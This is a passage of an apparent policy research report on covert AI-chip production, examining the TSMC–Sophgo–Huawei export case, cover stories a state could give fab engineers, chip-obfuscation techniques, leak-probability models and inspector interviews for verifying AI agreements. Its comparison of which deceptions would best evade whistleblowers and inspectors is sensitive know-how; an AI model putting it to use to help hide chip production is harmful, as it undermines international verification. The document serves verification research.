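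Reuters reported only that TSMC might face a penalty, although SemiAnalysis wrote that the company "is being fined". The government had taken no public action against TSMC at the time, and no settlement appears to have become public since. TSMC says it is committed to complying with the law and is cooperating with the Commerce Department.

Sophgo may not have been the only such customer. In January 2025, *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor* (Che, 2025) reported that a client review had led TSMC to drop PowerAIR, a little-known company in Singapore. TSMC could not identify the end user of the chips PowerAIR had ordered, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ends contract with Singapore-based company over alleged Huawei ties*. Patel and colleagues allege that Huawei kept using shell companies to obtain network switches and a 5 nm data-centre processor from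 TSMC.

The affair also changed the rules for foundries. Since 2023, American guidance had treated a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. The Bureau later found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed its performance limits, and that customers could misrepresent their chips' capabilities. In January 2025 it adopted a rule based on facts a foundry can check. A foundry knows the process node immediately and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless an approved designer or packaging company, or other specified evidence, shows otherwise.

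Enforcement has been less clear. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce a related rule on AI exports, which created doubt about the foundry rule. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on China, wrote to demand that the government enforce the foundry rule and called Sophgo a front company for Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Another rule, which took effect in November, gives foundries fewer ways to clear chips from unapproved designers, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

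### What TSMC's engineers did not know

If the American account is right, TSMC's staff made two to three million dies without knowing who the chips were for or, therefore, that making them broke export rules. As far as is publicly known, nobody inside the fab raised the alarm before an outside laboratory opened the finished product.

None of this shows that the engineers didn't know they were making large AI dies. Heim told Reuters that the design was for AI applications and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. But Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argues that a foundry cannot work out who originally developed a design or who will use it. It adds, however, that a die with tens of billions of transistors from a little-known affiliate of a Bitcoin-mining company should probably have caused alarm.

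Both could be true of different people. A lithography engineer would have known the size of the die without thinking about who owned Sophgo, while someone in sales would have known who the owners were but perhaps not how unusual the die was. Managers who knew both facts had a commercial reason not to ask awkward questions about a customer that was spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

Whoever prepared the order knew much more. Somebody had to supply a layout that matched Huawei's processor, adapt it to TSMC's process and decide how to test it, and Huawei's engineers had to fit the dies into packages with memory. The deception hid the product's real purpose from the fab, but it did not reduce the number of engineers who needed to know that purpose to design and use the chip.

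A state cheating on an agreement that allowed some AI chips could copy this method. Its fab would openly make a lawful processor for a civilian company, which would pass some of the chips to a secret data centre. The engineers would know what the chip was and how many they had made, and could share everything they knew to raise yield. Hiding the buyer would achieve much less if the agreement banned the chip altogether.

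The state might also avoid the kind of discovery that exposed Sophgo. TechInsights could obtain one of Huawei's processors because Huawei sold them. An outside laboratory would find it much harder to obtain chips that went straight from the packaging plant to a guarded government data centre, unless the fab sold the same chip openly. An investigator who took apart a lawful chip would find exactly what the fab had declared.

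Memory suppliers can be misled in a similar way. Patel and colleagues say that CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that contained HBM, in which case the package would have been mainly a container for the memory. This may deceive a customs officer, but someone who tested the package before shipping would be well placed to notice that the processor did nothing.

### Hiding a chip's function from its manufacturer

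Researchers have proposed technical ways for a designer to use a fab without trusting it, mostly to stop the fab from copying the design, making extra chips or inserting hidden circuits. A government can also use secure fabs with cleared staff, but that relies on the staff's loyalty instead of their ignorance. A state that wanted to keep its own fab workers from recognising an AI chip would need these techniques to do something slightly different, because hiding exactly how a chip multiplies numbers doesn't necessarily hide that it is full of multipliers. Ilhan and colleagues reviewed protections against tampering during manufacture and concluded that no single technique was enough even for that.

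In split manufacturing, one factory makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, and another adds the upper layers. Staff at the first factory see the components but not all the connections between them.

Split fabrication can work with little loss of performance, at least on old processes. Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues (2014), in *Building Trusted ICs Using Split Fabrication*, made test chips at 130 nm and found that splitting the work after the first metal layer had a negligible effect on area and speed. But the second fab then needs equipment precise enough for almost all the wiring, which at 7 nm means a second advanced fab. If the split comes at a higher layer, the second fab can be simpler, but staff at the first can see more of the circuit.

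The missing connections can also be guessed, because design software tends to place components that exchange signals close together to keep the wires short. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri (2013), in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?*, used patterns like this to reconnect 96 percent of the hidden wires correctly in a set of test circuits. Designers can make the connections harder to guess by moving components or rerouting wires, but longer wires make a chip slower.

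An engineer trying to identify an AI chip would not need to reconstruct it so completely. Memory cells and repeated blocks are already visible in the lower layers. The first fab also knows the die size and the number of wafers, and the second can see the shape of the finished wiring, including the contacts for HBM.

The transfer could also lower yield. If handling and aligning the wafers added an illustrative 0.02 defects per square centimetre, the defects would ruin about 12 percent of otherwise working AI dies, compared with 2 percent of the smaller phone processors. More seriously, the first fab cannot fully test an unfinished chip, so its engineers would have to wait for results from the second. Someone would need to combine data from both fabs to explain a failure.

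Logic locking adds gates that make the chip work correctly only when it receives a secret string of ones and zeros, called the key. In a simple version, an extra gate on a wire passes the signal unchanged if its key bit is right and swaps ones and zeros if the bit is wrong. The designer loads the key after manufacture, so the factory never needs it.

A 128-bit key of this kind adds 128 gates to a chip with billions of transistors, so it takes up almost no area. The designer has to keep the gates off the slowest paths, where they would reduce the chip's speed. Stronger schemes add more circuitry.

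In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Encryption Algorithms*, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015) showed how to find the key from a locked netlist and a working chip. Their software looks for an input on which different keys would produce different outputs, tries it on the working chip and discards every key that gives the wrong answer. It repeats this until the remaining keys all behave the same way. The attack unlocked 418 of 441 test circuits, covering six locking methods. Some later methods resist it by making each wrong key fail on very few inputs, but then a chip with the wrong key works almost normally.

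The attack could be difficult inside a secretive fab, because a curious engineer might not have an unlocked chip. But the engineer wouldn't need the key to recognise an AI processor, because the extra gates don't move the memory, the large arrays of arithmetic units or the HBM connections. The die and package also look the same, and the number of wafers doesn't change.

Locking would be more useful for hiding performance. Testers could check a locked chip for broken gates without running real AI calculations on it, and a small team elsewhere could then load the key and measure its speed. But the fab's product engineers could no longer tell whether a small electrical drift mattered to the finished processor unless that team told them.

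**Programming the chip after manufacture.** A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, contains general-purpose logic blocks and switches, and its owner sets its function later by loading a file. The people who make it can't tell from the silicon what the owner will use it for. Of the three techniques, this comes closest to keeping staff ignorant of a chip's purpose.

Using an FPGA is also by far the most wasteful option. *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007) compared FPGAs with fixed-function chips made on 90 nm processes. FPGA circuits built only from general-purpose logic took up 35 times as much area on average, ran at between a third and a quarter of the speed, and used about 14 times as much power for switching. Built-in memory and multipliers reduced the area ratio to 18, and Kuon and Rose estimated that heavy use of them could bring it below five.

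In the favourable case of five times the area and a third of the speed, a state would need about 15 times as much silicon for the same computing power, so an order of 500 wafers would become 7,500. Modern chips would give different ratios, but an increase anywhere near this size would leave the state with far more to hide, because more wafers would pass through the fab and the data centre would need more packages and electricity.

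The designer can recover much of the loss by adding blocks built for AI arithmetic. FPGA makers already sell chips with such blocks, some of them with HBM. But the more of the die these blocks occupy, the more easily an engineer can guess what the chip is for. The state would also be paying for flexibility it didn't intend to use, and its packaging staff would still mount large dies next to stacks of memory.

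## Which cover stories would fit what staff can see

A cover story has to fit what staff see in their work, including evidence of the process node, the die size, the number of wafers, and the memory and packaging. It also has to account for the secrecy if the fab bans phones, keeps teams apart and replaces product names with numbers.

### A million secret chips

To test the stories, suppose a state wants to make a million AI packages a year in secret, each with two logic dies of 400 square millimetres. It needs two million working dies. A wafer holds about 143 dies of this size, by the formula given earlier, and at a yield of 40 percent about 57 of them work. The number of wafers is then

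2,000,000 / (143 × 0.40) ≈ 35,000 a year, or about 2,900 a month.

The secret programme would nearly match Huawei's whole output of its newest chip, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend units for 2026 includes about 1.07 million 950s, each with two dies of roughly this size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that, of 20.2 million AI chips produced, researchers could trace all but about a million to an owner. One year of secret production would roughly double the number they could not trace.

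Whether staff would notice 2,900 extra wafers a month depends on the fab. That is about 35,000 a year, or roughly a third of one percent of TSMC's output, but it would be nearly a tenth of production in a single fab that started 30,000 wafers a month. The order would be very large for China's chip industry. SMIC had run "tens of thousands" of wafers of the main Ascend die by October 2024, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024). The secret programme might need that many wafers in one year.

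Memory could be an even tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM will be enough for only about 240,000 Ascend 950s in 2026. A million packages with domestic HBM would take roughly four times that supply, and the memory plants' staff would need a cover story too.

The table rates how well each story would fit this programme on a 7 nm process. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence below and the physical clues described earlier.

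| Story | Process node | Die size | Volume | Memory and packaging | Secrecy rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older (legacy) chips | No | Rarely | Yes | No | No |
| Military chips | Partly | Partly | Small runs only | Partly | Yes |
| Gaming graphics processors | Yes | Larger models | Yes | Rarely | Partly |
| Network switch chips | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Some | Partly |
| Processors for self-driving cars | Yes | Larger models | Yes | Only without HBM | Partly |
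| Bitcoin-mining chips | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| AI chips the state has declared | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the declared total stays private | Yes | Mostly |

### Older chips

Managers could tell staff that the fab makes legacy chips, which use older processes such as 28 nm and go into household appliances, cars and industrial machines. Such chips would not seem threatening, but the story would fail if the fab used an advanced process, because staff could see that the work was different.

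In a 28 nm chip the transistors are usually flat. At 7 nm the current flows through thin upright fins of silicon, which etching engineers have to cut and measurement staff have to check. A lithography machine can print most layers of a 28 nm chip in one exposure. A fab can make 7 nm chips without EUV machines, but Abt explains in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that this adds a lot of complexity. Engineers either build up the finest layers from several exposures, or print a set of lines, coat the sides with a thin film and remove the original lines, which leaves two lines for each one printed. The lithography, deposition and etching engineers all know when they are using these methods, and no company would pay for them to make a washing-machine chip. Staff who handle masks would also see far more of them than an older chip needs.

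A smaller lie about the node could succeed. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, judges a process by the spacing of its fins, its transistor gates and the wires in its second metal layer. SMIC's fins are further apart than those in TSMC's 10 nm process, and the other two spacings are the same as TSMC's, so there was a real argument about whether SMIC had a 7 nm process at all. If a fab called such a process "10 nm", even its own engineers would find that hard to contradict, though they could not mistake the process for 28 nm.

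These labels are flexible. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala report that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, renamed a process of 17 or 18.5 nm as 19 nm after American regulators changed how they measured memory chips. The process stayed the same but went from restricted to unrestricted.

The gap between a label and what a plant can do is more serious at SMIC's two linked buildings. One is on the American blacklist, but the other can import equipment with both ordinary and advanced uses because it officially runs only legacy processes. A wafer of AI chips could leave the blacklisted building on an overhead track, or wafer bridge, be processed on one of these machines and return. Patel and colleagues clearly believe this happens, but they infer it from the layout and give no direct evidence of restricted wafers crossing the bridge.

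The legacy label was also meant for regulators, and nothing suggests that SMIC's staff believed it. It might convince guards, drivers and office staff, and perhaps operators who only move sealed boxes, but engineers who worked on a visiting wafer would know that it was not a legacy product.

### Military chips

A military story is the best explanation for strict secrecy. Engineers expect a weapons project to have code names and guards, and most would hesitate to ask what the chip was for. For example, someone familiar with recruitment for the secret lithography project in Shenzhen said that the work was classified under national security rules, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. That explanation was true, but a false one would discourage questions just as well.

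The problem is volume, because armed forces buy few chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 SIA Factbook* (2025) puts governments' share of world chip sales, including military purchases, at 1.0 percent in 2024, or about $6.3 billion. WSTS, the industry's statistics organisation, reports in *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026) that world sales grew by 26.2 percent in 2025 and government-related demand by only 15 percent, which implies that the share fell to about 0.9 percent. LaRocca's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026) reports that WSTS expects sales of $1.5 trillion in 2026, so government demand would have to nearly double in a year to keep its share.

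Other estimates are higher. ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* puts military and aerospace chips at $6.84 billion to $25 billion in 2023, or 1.3 to 4.7 percent of the market.

The secret programme would be much larger than any of these figures if measured by the price of finished packages. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the HBM version of the Ascend 950, so a million packages would be worth $20 billion, about three times what the world's governments spent on chips in 2024. But fab staff would see a much smaller order, because most of that value is added after the wafers leave the fab. At $10,000 each, the 35,000 wafers would cost $350 million, which a large military could plausibly spend.

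Wafer counts are a better guide to what a planner would find odd. The American defence department buys many kinds of chip in small numbers, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). Even raising an order from 10,000 to 100,000 chips would leave it below the scale modern chip development needs. If those chips measured 100 square millimetres and the fab had the same defect density as in the example, 100,000 of them would take about 200 wafers. The secret programme would need about 15 times as many wafers every month.

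Engineers might also be surprised to see a military chip on an advanced process. The American military buys chips from secure plants through the Trusted Foundry programme, whose most advanced process around 2018 was 90 nm. National Defense University's *Warfighter Advantage* (2025) reports that students from the university who visited GlobalFoundries heard about its role in supplying "secure, legacy chips" to the defence industry. Engineers in China may have different expectations, since the state there more openly directs commercial chipmakers towards military goals.

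Armed forces increasingly want AI, and the National Academies say that new defence technologies need very large volumes of the most advanced commercial chips. A cover story about a military supercomputer would therefore fit the die size, the memory and even the volume. But the engineers would then know they were making AI chips. The story could only reassure them if the agreement exempted military chips or if they believed the state had declared these chips.

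A military cover story that leaves out AI could still work for a small programme. To make 50,000 packages a year, the fab would need about 1,750 wafers, or fewer than 150 a month. Planners might believe that volume was for a big radar project, but the engineers who study the layout would be much harder to convince.

### Other commercial chips

Some ordinary products look a lot like AI chips, such as the graphics processors that people buy by the millions for gaming computers. But product engineers expect to test whether a graphics processor can draw images and drive a screen. An AI chip often has no display output, and a test engineer would soon ask why it was missing.

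A network switch chip directs traffic between computers, so its testers send it packets of data and check that they come out at the right port. Fast data connections take up much of the die's edge. The production volume would also be suspicious, because one switch serves many processors, so a data centre needs far fewer switches than AI chips.

A processor for self-driving cars is a closer match for an AI chip without HBM, such as the 950PR. It has arrays of multipliers and uses memory similar to a phone's, and a large carmaker could believably order a million a year. A car chip would be tested differently, though, because carmakers want proof that it will work for years in both freezing and very hot conditions. They also often audit the plants that make their chips. Packaging engineers would also wonder why a car needed two large dies and so much power.

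The 950PR's memory would make a cover story easier to tell at the memory plant. CXMT already makes similar low-power memory in large quantities, so its workers could believe they were supplying a phone company. But if the memory is a custom design, which Epoch AI considers possible, the engineers who developed it would know that no phone could use it.

Commercial products also have customers, who send engineers to the fab, complain about faults and announce launch dates. If a fab made a million graphics processors a year, its staff would expect to find them in shops and product reviews. An employee who searched for them and found nothing would have reason to doubt the cover story, even without access to confidential files.

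China's advanced fabs have made Bitcoin-mining chips before. In 2022 TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC appeared to have used 7 nm technology to make a chip for a mining machine. Until then, the most advanced SMIC process TechInsights had seen was 14 nm. TechInsights had bought the chip on the open market, according to *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*. A follow-up, TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, found similarities between SMIC's process and TSMC's 7 nm process.

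SMIC's 7 nm process was not a secret even before a teardown first identified it in a mining chip. Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, points out that people in the industry had long known that designs for it existed. *SMIC shipping 7nm ICs* notes that SMIC itself said in 2020 that it had completed the design handover for a 7 nm chip from the company Innosilicon.

There is no evidence that the mining chip was a cover. It was probably a good first product for an immature process. TechInsights called it a possible stepping stone to a true 7 nm process, since mining chips need little memory and SMIC could make one before perfecting the dense memory cells that other processors require.

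A fab could therefore tell its engineers, truthfully, that they were developing a process for mining chips. They would have no reason to doubt this until an AI chip arrived. The MinerVa die measured 4.6 by 4.2 millimetres, according to Appuals' *China's SMIC is allegedly copying TSMC's technology*, so about 3,500 would fit on a wafer, while the AI chip's wafer map would show 143. The AI chip would also have large blocks of memory, which a mining chip does not have, and the yield engineers would have to deal with failures in them. By 2024 SMIC was using its 7 nm-class technology for a phone processor and the Ascend 910B, so a process that begins with mining chips can move on to AI chips within a couple of years.

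### AI chips that staff believe are declared

All these stories try to hide what the chip is. The state could instead tell its engineers that they are making AI chips and let them believe it has declared all of them. Nobody would have to explain away the die, the memory or the tests. Chipmakers guard their AI designs closely anyway, so code names and restricted files would seem normal.

A story about declared AI chips is probably the strongest if the agreement allows some of them, because engineers can still study the layout, compare failures and ask the designers which blocks matter. At the yields that the earlier model gives after a year, a million packages would take about 38,000 wafers in an open fab and 62,000 in a secretive one. Hiding the product can therefore increase the number of wafers that have to be explained, and a story about declared AI chips avoids most of that increase.

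Staff would also have little reason to check this cover story, since engineers in most regulated industries never read the reports their employers send to the government. Similarly, TSMC's engineers could make Sophgo's dies without knowing that the sale was illegal.

Scher and colleagues expect an agreement like theirs to produce whistleblowers, because states would probably sign one only if concern about AI were widespread. That is a good reason to think engineers who discovered a violation might report it. But an engineer who is worried about AI may be glad to work at a plant if they believe its chips are declared. Widespread concern would help the verifier more if it also made engineers ask to see the declared figures.

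Inspections could even strengthen the cover story, because someone who passed an inspector's camera every morning would naturally assume that the fab's output was lawful. Baker describes how nuclear inspectors regularly measure material at declared plants, check the layout and keep the site under surveillance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes similar checks for fabs, including cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. In an undeclared fab, managers might say that inspectors stayed away because a secret arrangement protected a sensitive site, but staff who knew how inspections worked elsewhere might doubt this.

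The story fails if the agreement bans new AI chips altogether, unless staff believe in an exemption. It is also vulnerable if the state publishes each fab's declared output, because a planner could compare that figure with actual production. If a fab declared a million packages a year and secretly made another million, its planners would see about 5,800 wafers a month, while the declared output would account for only 2,900.

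The comparison would be inconclusive because the number of chips depends on yield. A planner who did not know the yield might assume it was 20 percent instead of 40, which would account for the whole difference. A yield engineer would know the yield but might not know how many wafers the fab had started. A smaller fraud would be even harder to notice. If the fab exceeded its declared output by 10 percent, the extra 290 wafers a month could pass for experiments and scrap.

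Declared figures might also stay confidential. Companies often treat production volumes and yields as trade secrets, and a state could use that as a respectable reason to keep the figures from staff. An agreement that made the totals public, even only national totals, would remove some of this secrecy.

### How a story wears out

Staff gather evidence for years, so a cover story that fits at first can fail later. In the earlier example of a fab with 2,000 workers, 390 engineers could recognise the deception. If each has a 5 percent chance per year of seeing through the story, about 56 of them would have done so after three years. If each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of reporting the violation, as before, the chance that nobody reports it in those three years is about 92 percent, compared with about 31 percent if all 390 had known from the start.

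The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that engineers never talk to one another. One engineer who works out the truth can tell ten others over lunch. Managers can't easily fix this with a second cover story, because it gives people a reason to ask why the first one was false.

Hiring regularly puts a cover story at risk. If one in ten of those engineers left each year, the fab would need 39 replacements, and the most useful candidates would have worked on similar chips. A recruit from a graphics company would know what a graphics processor should contain. A fab that claims to make car processors also can't advertise for specialists in stacking HBM without making its current staff curious. People who leave are a risk too, because they can compare their old work with what their next employer makes.

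Conflicting instructions can expose a cover story within a day. A test engineer who believes a chip is for network switches may receive a target for how fast it should multiply matrices. A packaging supervisor may be told that the customer is a carmaker, then see a military address on the shipping label. If staff believe the chips have been declared, the risk comes from instructions about records. An operator told to move 20 boxes out of a building before an inspection, or to leave a batch off the inventory, has reason to think the fab is deceiving inspectors, which a wafer map would not reveal.

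Engineers also move between teams, usually to help. If the lithography group has heard that the product is a radar chip and the packaging group thinks it is a graphics processor, the first engineer to work with both will find the contradiction. Giving everyone the same story avoids this, but that story has to satisfy the engineers who see the most. Isolating teams also protects a story. Huawei does this, and few of its employees know the full scope of the chip effort, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. But isolation stops experienced people from going where the fab needs them.

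News from outside can give staff context that their managers withheld. When Reuters described the Shenzhen laboratory and Huawei's role in December 2025, an engineer who had known only one team's work could read about the rest of the project. Satellite images had already revealed several large facilities that Huawei had quickly built in the city, according to a Financial Times report cited in Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips*. Censorship could keep such reports from many workers, but engineers travel and have former colleagues abroad. A report that a foreign government suspected undeclared AI chip production in a certain city would mean much more to someone who worked in a fab there and already doubted the radar cover story.

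## What inspectors could learn from staff who know little

Keeping workers ignorant protects a secret better against whistleblowers than against inspectors' interviews. A worker who still believes a cover story knows of no violation to report, but might answer an inspector's question honestly and reveal the true value of a number that the state has falsified.

### Two published assessments

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart write that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult" and that international regulation with whistleblower programmes may be enough to detect one. They estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and think a country would struggle to build state-of-the-art chip production without them. A verifier could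 track where these people worked. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so Scher and Thiergart expect both could be ready in less than a year.

Baker and colleagues also consider these methods simple but are less sure that they would work. A state could limit the violation to a small group of people it had vetted and kept under surveillance. With enough compartmentalization and loyalty, perhaps all of them would lie to inspectors. Rewards and protection for whistleblowers would help the verifier, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear whether these measures would be enough against a major effort by the state.

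The two assessments differ mainly on how many people must know. Scher and Thiergart discuss a whole new supply chain, with its own plants, machines and materials. Baker and colleagues mostly discuss developing AI models, which takes far fewer people. OpenAI, for example, named 287 contributors to GPT-4.

A secret programme inside an existing fab falls in between, because it needs no new supply chain but a couple of thousand people might work in the building. If all of them had to know about the violation, Scher and Thiergart's confidence would be reasonable. If only 30 had to know, Baker and colleagues' doubts would be more convincing. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. That is a reason to expect cheating in declared fabs, which don't have to be hidden.

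### How the number of people changes the odds

If N people know about the violation and each independently has a chance p of disclosing it in any year, the earlier calculation of the chance of silence becomes, over t years, (1 − p)^(Nt). For small p this is very close to

exp(−pNt)

Earlier examples assumed that p was 0.1 percent. An agreement that offered rewards and asylum might raise it to 0.5 percent, although that figure is also a guess. The chance that everyone stays silent for three years would then be almost zero if 2,000 people know, 22 percent if 100 know, and 64 percent if 30 know. Because the formula multiplies p by N, halving the number of people who know helps the state as much as halving each person's chance of talking.

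Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three American secrets that eventually came out. They were the National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme PRISM, misleading forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors observed Black men with syphilis without properly treating them. For each secret, Grimes took the largest number of people who might have been involved and the number of years until exposure, then calculated the rate at which the secret had an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

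| Secret | Most people involved | Years to exposure | Disclosures per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

All three rates are far below 0.5 percent, which is 5,000 per million. The next table gives the chance that a secret survives three years at different rates, calculated as exp(−pNt). The row for 390 people matches the earlier estimate of how many engineers in a fab of 2,000 might recognise an AI chip.

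| People who know | 4.09 per million | 245 per million | 1,000 per million (0.1%) | 5,000 per million (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98% | 23% | 0.2% | almost 0 |
| 390 | 99.5% | 75% | 31% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 93% | 74% | 22% |
| 30 | almost 100% | 98% | 91% | 64% |

At the lowest rate, all 2,000 people would probably stay silent, and keeping 1,970 of them ignorant would raise the chance of silence by only about two percentage points. A state that believed this figure would have little reason to give up working chips for secrecy between teams. At the FBI rate, cutting the number who know from 2,000 to 100 would greatly raise the chance of silence.

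Grimes's formula for the chance of exposure is slightly different: 1 − exp(−t·(1 − (1 − p)^N)). It gives nearly the same answers when pN is small, but for 2,000 people at the FBI rate, it gives a 31 percent chance of silence instead of 23 percent.

The number of people who know can also change. Grimes (2016) amended the general equation in *Correction* because the original was valid only for a constant number. In a fab where staff gradually work out the truth, Nt becomes the sum of the years each person has known. If the informed group grew steadily from 30 to 130 over three years, that total would be 240. If each person had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking per year, the chance of silence would be 30 percent, compared with 64 percent if the group had stayed at 30.

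### How far to trust the leak rates

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticizes Grimes's model for several reasons. One is that Grimes could study only secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many others never did. Leaving those out makes people seem more likely to talk than they are, though Hagen's other criticisms do not all imply that the model overestimates this likelihood.

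Grimes also based the number of people involved on the size of the institutions, although far fewer may have been in a position to expose the secret. This makes each person seem less likely to talk. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the same six years would imply a leak rate per person 100 times higher, and 2,000 people at that rate would have only a 9 percent chance of staying silent for three years. The very low estimate of p, which makes keeping engineers ignorant look pointless, therefore depends on ignoring compartmentalization.

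Three cases are also a small sample, and these have little in common. Hagen points out that doctors openly published results from the Tuskegee experiment in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden took extraordinary risks to reveal the NSA's surveillance. Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher Dentith that none of the people who exposed the three secrets had taken part in the wrongdoing. Frederic Whitehurst, for example, had no part in the fraud he exposed at the FBI laboratory. Similarly, an engineer who had not been told a fab's secret could notice something wrong and expose it.

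Grimes also assumed that one leak is enough to expose a secret, which Hagen disputes. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Newspapers reported this and Congress took an interest, but little changed until Snowden produced proof. A verifier might make better use of an unproved report than a newspaper can, because the verifier could send inspectors to the reported site.

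The assumption of independence is probably the hardest to defend. Grimes's *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) treats disclosures as independent events that occur at a rate unaffected by earlier events. But people in the same fab share managers, security officers and a political climate. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero, because the whole workforce is too loyal or frightened to talk, or 1 percent. The average is still 0.5 percent, but the chance that 2,000 people stay silent for three years rises from almost nothing to 50 percent. For 30 people it is 70 percent. Keeping staff ignorant would still help the state, but much less than the basic formula suggests.

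### Checking a declaration without knowing of a violation

The leak calculation counts only people who know that the state is cheating. Other employees still know how many wafers the fab started last month, how many dies worked or how much memory arrived from the supplier. Baker and colleagues point out that an employee who is unaware of a violation may still know something inconsistent with what the state has declared. This is the main weakness of keeping staff ignorant, because it is easier to hide what a number means from the person who works with it than to hide the number itself.

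Their proposal for whistleblower programmes includes a way to find such inconsistencies. The verifier secures a building near the workplace, since employees' phones and computers may be under surveillance. The state has to send relevant employees there at regular intervals, and all visits should last equally long, so that neither a visit nor its length marks anyone out as an informer.

The employee checks the declarations that concern their own work. In the simplest version, the employer loads the declarations onto a personal computer. One representative of the verifier and one of the employer supervise the session, but neither can see the screen or keyboard, so the verifier learns no trade secrets from the screen and the employer cannot watch what the employee reads or types. To check that the employee has seen the same declaration that the state submitted elsewhere, the verifier may also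 take a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents.

Alternatively, an inspector can ask the employee for a figure and compare it with the declaration. The two sides agree beforehand which questions are allowed. If the inspector presses for other secrets, the employee can tell the employer.

Baker and colleagues designed this mainly for companies that develop AI, but it suits a fab well. Most of the relevant facts are simple numbers that ordinary staff need to do their jobs, and an engineer who believes the cover story has no reason to lie about them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists lie detectors among possible tools despite their doubtful reliability, but they would add nothing here.

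### Three numbers that do not fit

Take the earlier fab that declares a million AI packages a year and secretly makes another million, with 40 percent of its dies working. Suppose that each package has six stacks of memory. Ignoring packaging losses, an average month looks like this:

| | Declared | Actual | Who knows the actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started | 2,900 | 5,800 | Production planner |
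| Working dies | 166,000 | 332,000 | Test engineer |
| Memory stacks used | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | Packaging engineer |

The three employees may all believe that the state has declared every chip. The planner may know the chip only as product 47, and the test engineer may not know how many wafers the fab starts. But if inspectors show each of them the declared figure for their own part of the work, all three will say that it is about half what it should be.

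The state could try to make the declaration consistent by reporting all 5,800 wafers but a yield of 20 percent instead of 40. The planner would find the wafer count correct, but the test engineer would know that the yield was wrong. If the state also admitted the higher yield and claimed that half the working dies were in a warehouse, the packaging engineer's memory figure would contradict that claim.

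Staff who have never worked on the AI chip could still help inspectors check its yield. Under the Poisson model, a yield of 40 percent for a die of 4 square centimetres implies about 0.23 chip-killing defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of 1 square centimetre made on the same process should then yield about 80 percent. If the AI chip's yield were 20 percent, the phone processor's would be about 67 percent. An engineer who works on the phone processor could tell inspectors that its yield was 80 percent, which would give them reason to doubt a claim that the AI chip's was only 20.

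A surprisingly poor yield on a mature process is a good reason to ask more questions. It would not prove fraud, since a new design can have its own faults and defects often cluster. If secrecy between teams had lowered the yield, the state would be in an awkward position, because inspectors would ask why the engineers had not fixed it.

Staff who know little might still reveal what they aren't allowed to see. In a commercial foundry, the people improving a chip can normally see its test results. If a yield engineer told inspectors that security staff had forbidden this, the inspectors would want to know why this product was treated differently. Trade secrets or military work could be the real reason, so the engineer's answer would only be a lead.

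Smaller frauds would be harder to find. Wafers take months to pass through a fab, so those started in March do not match the dies tested in March. People also misremember figures. Inspectors would do better to compare a whole year's totals.

### How a state could respond

The state could keep the most useful people away from inspectors. It might transfer the planner before a visit, leave the packaging engineers off the staff list or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest checking identities against publications and social media, testing whether people know what their job requires and asking whether the number of staff in each role is normal. Impostors could also expose the deception, because the state would have to tell them at least that they were pretending to be somebody else.

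Baker and colleagues think it may be impractical for companies as large as TSMC to send all their staff. A fab with 2,000 workers could send them all in 100 working days at 20 visits a day, but choosing people by job would probably be more efficient.

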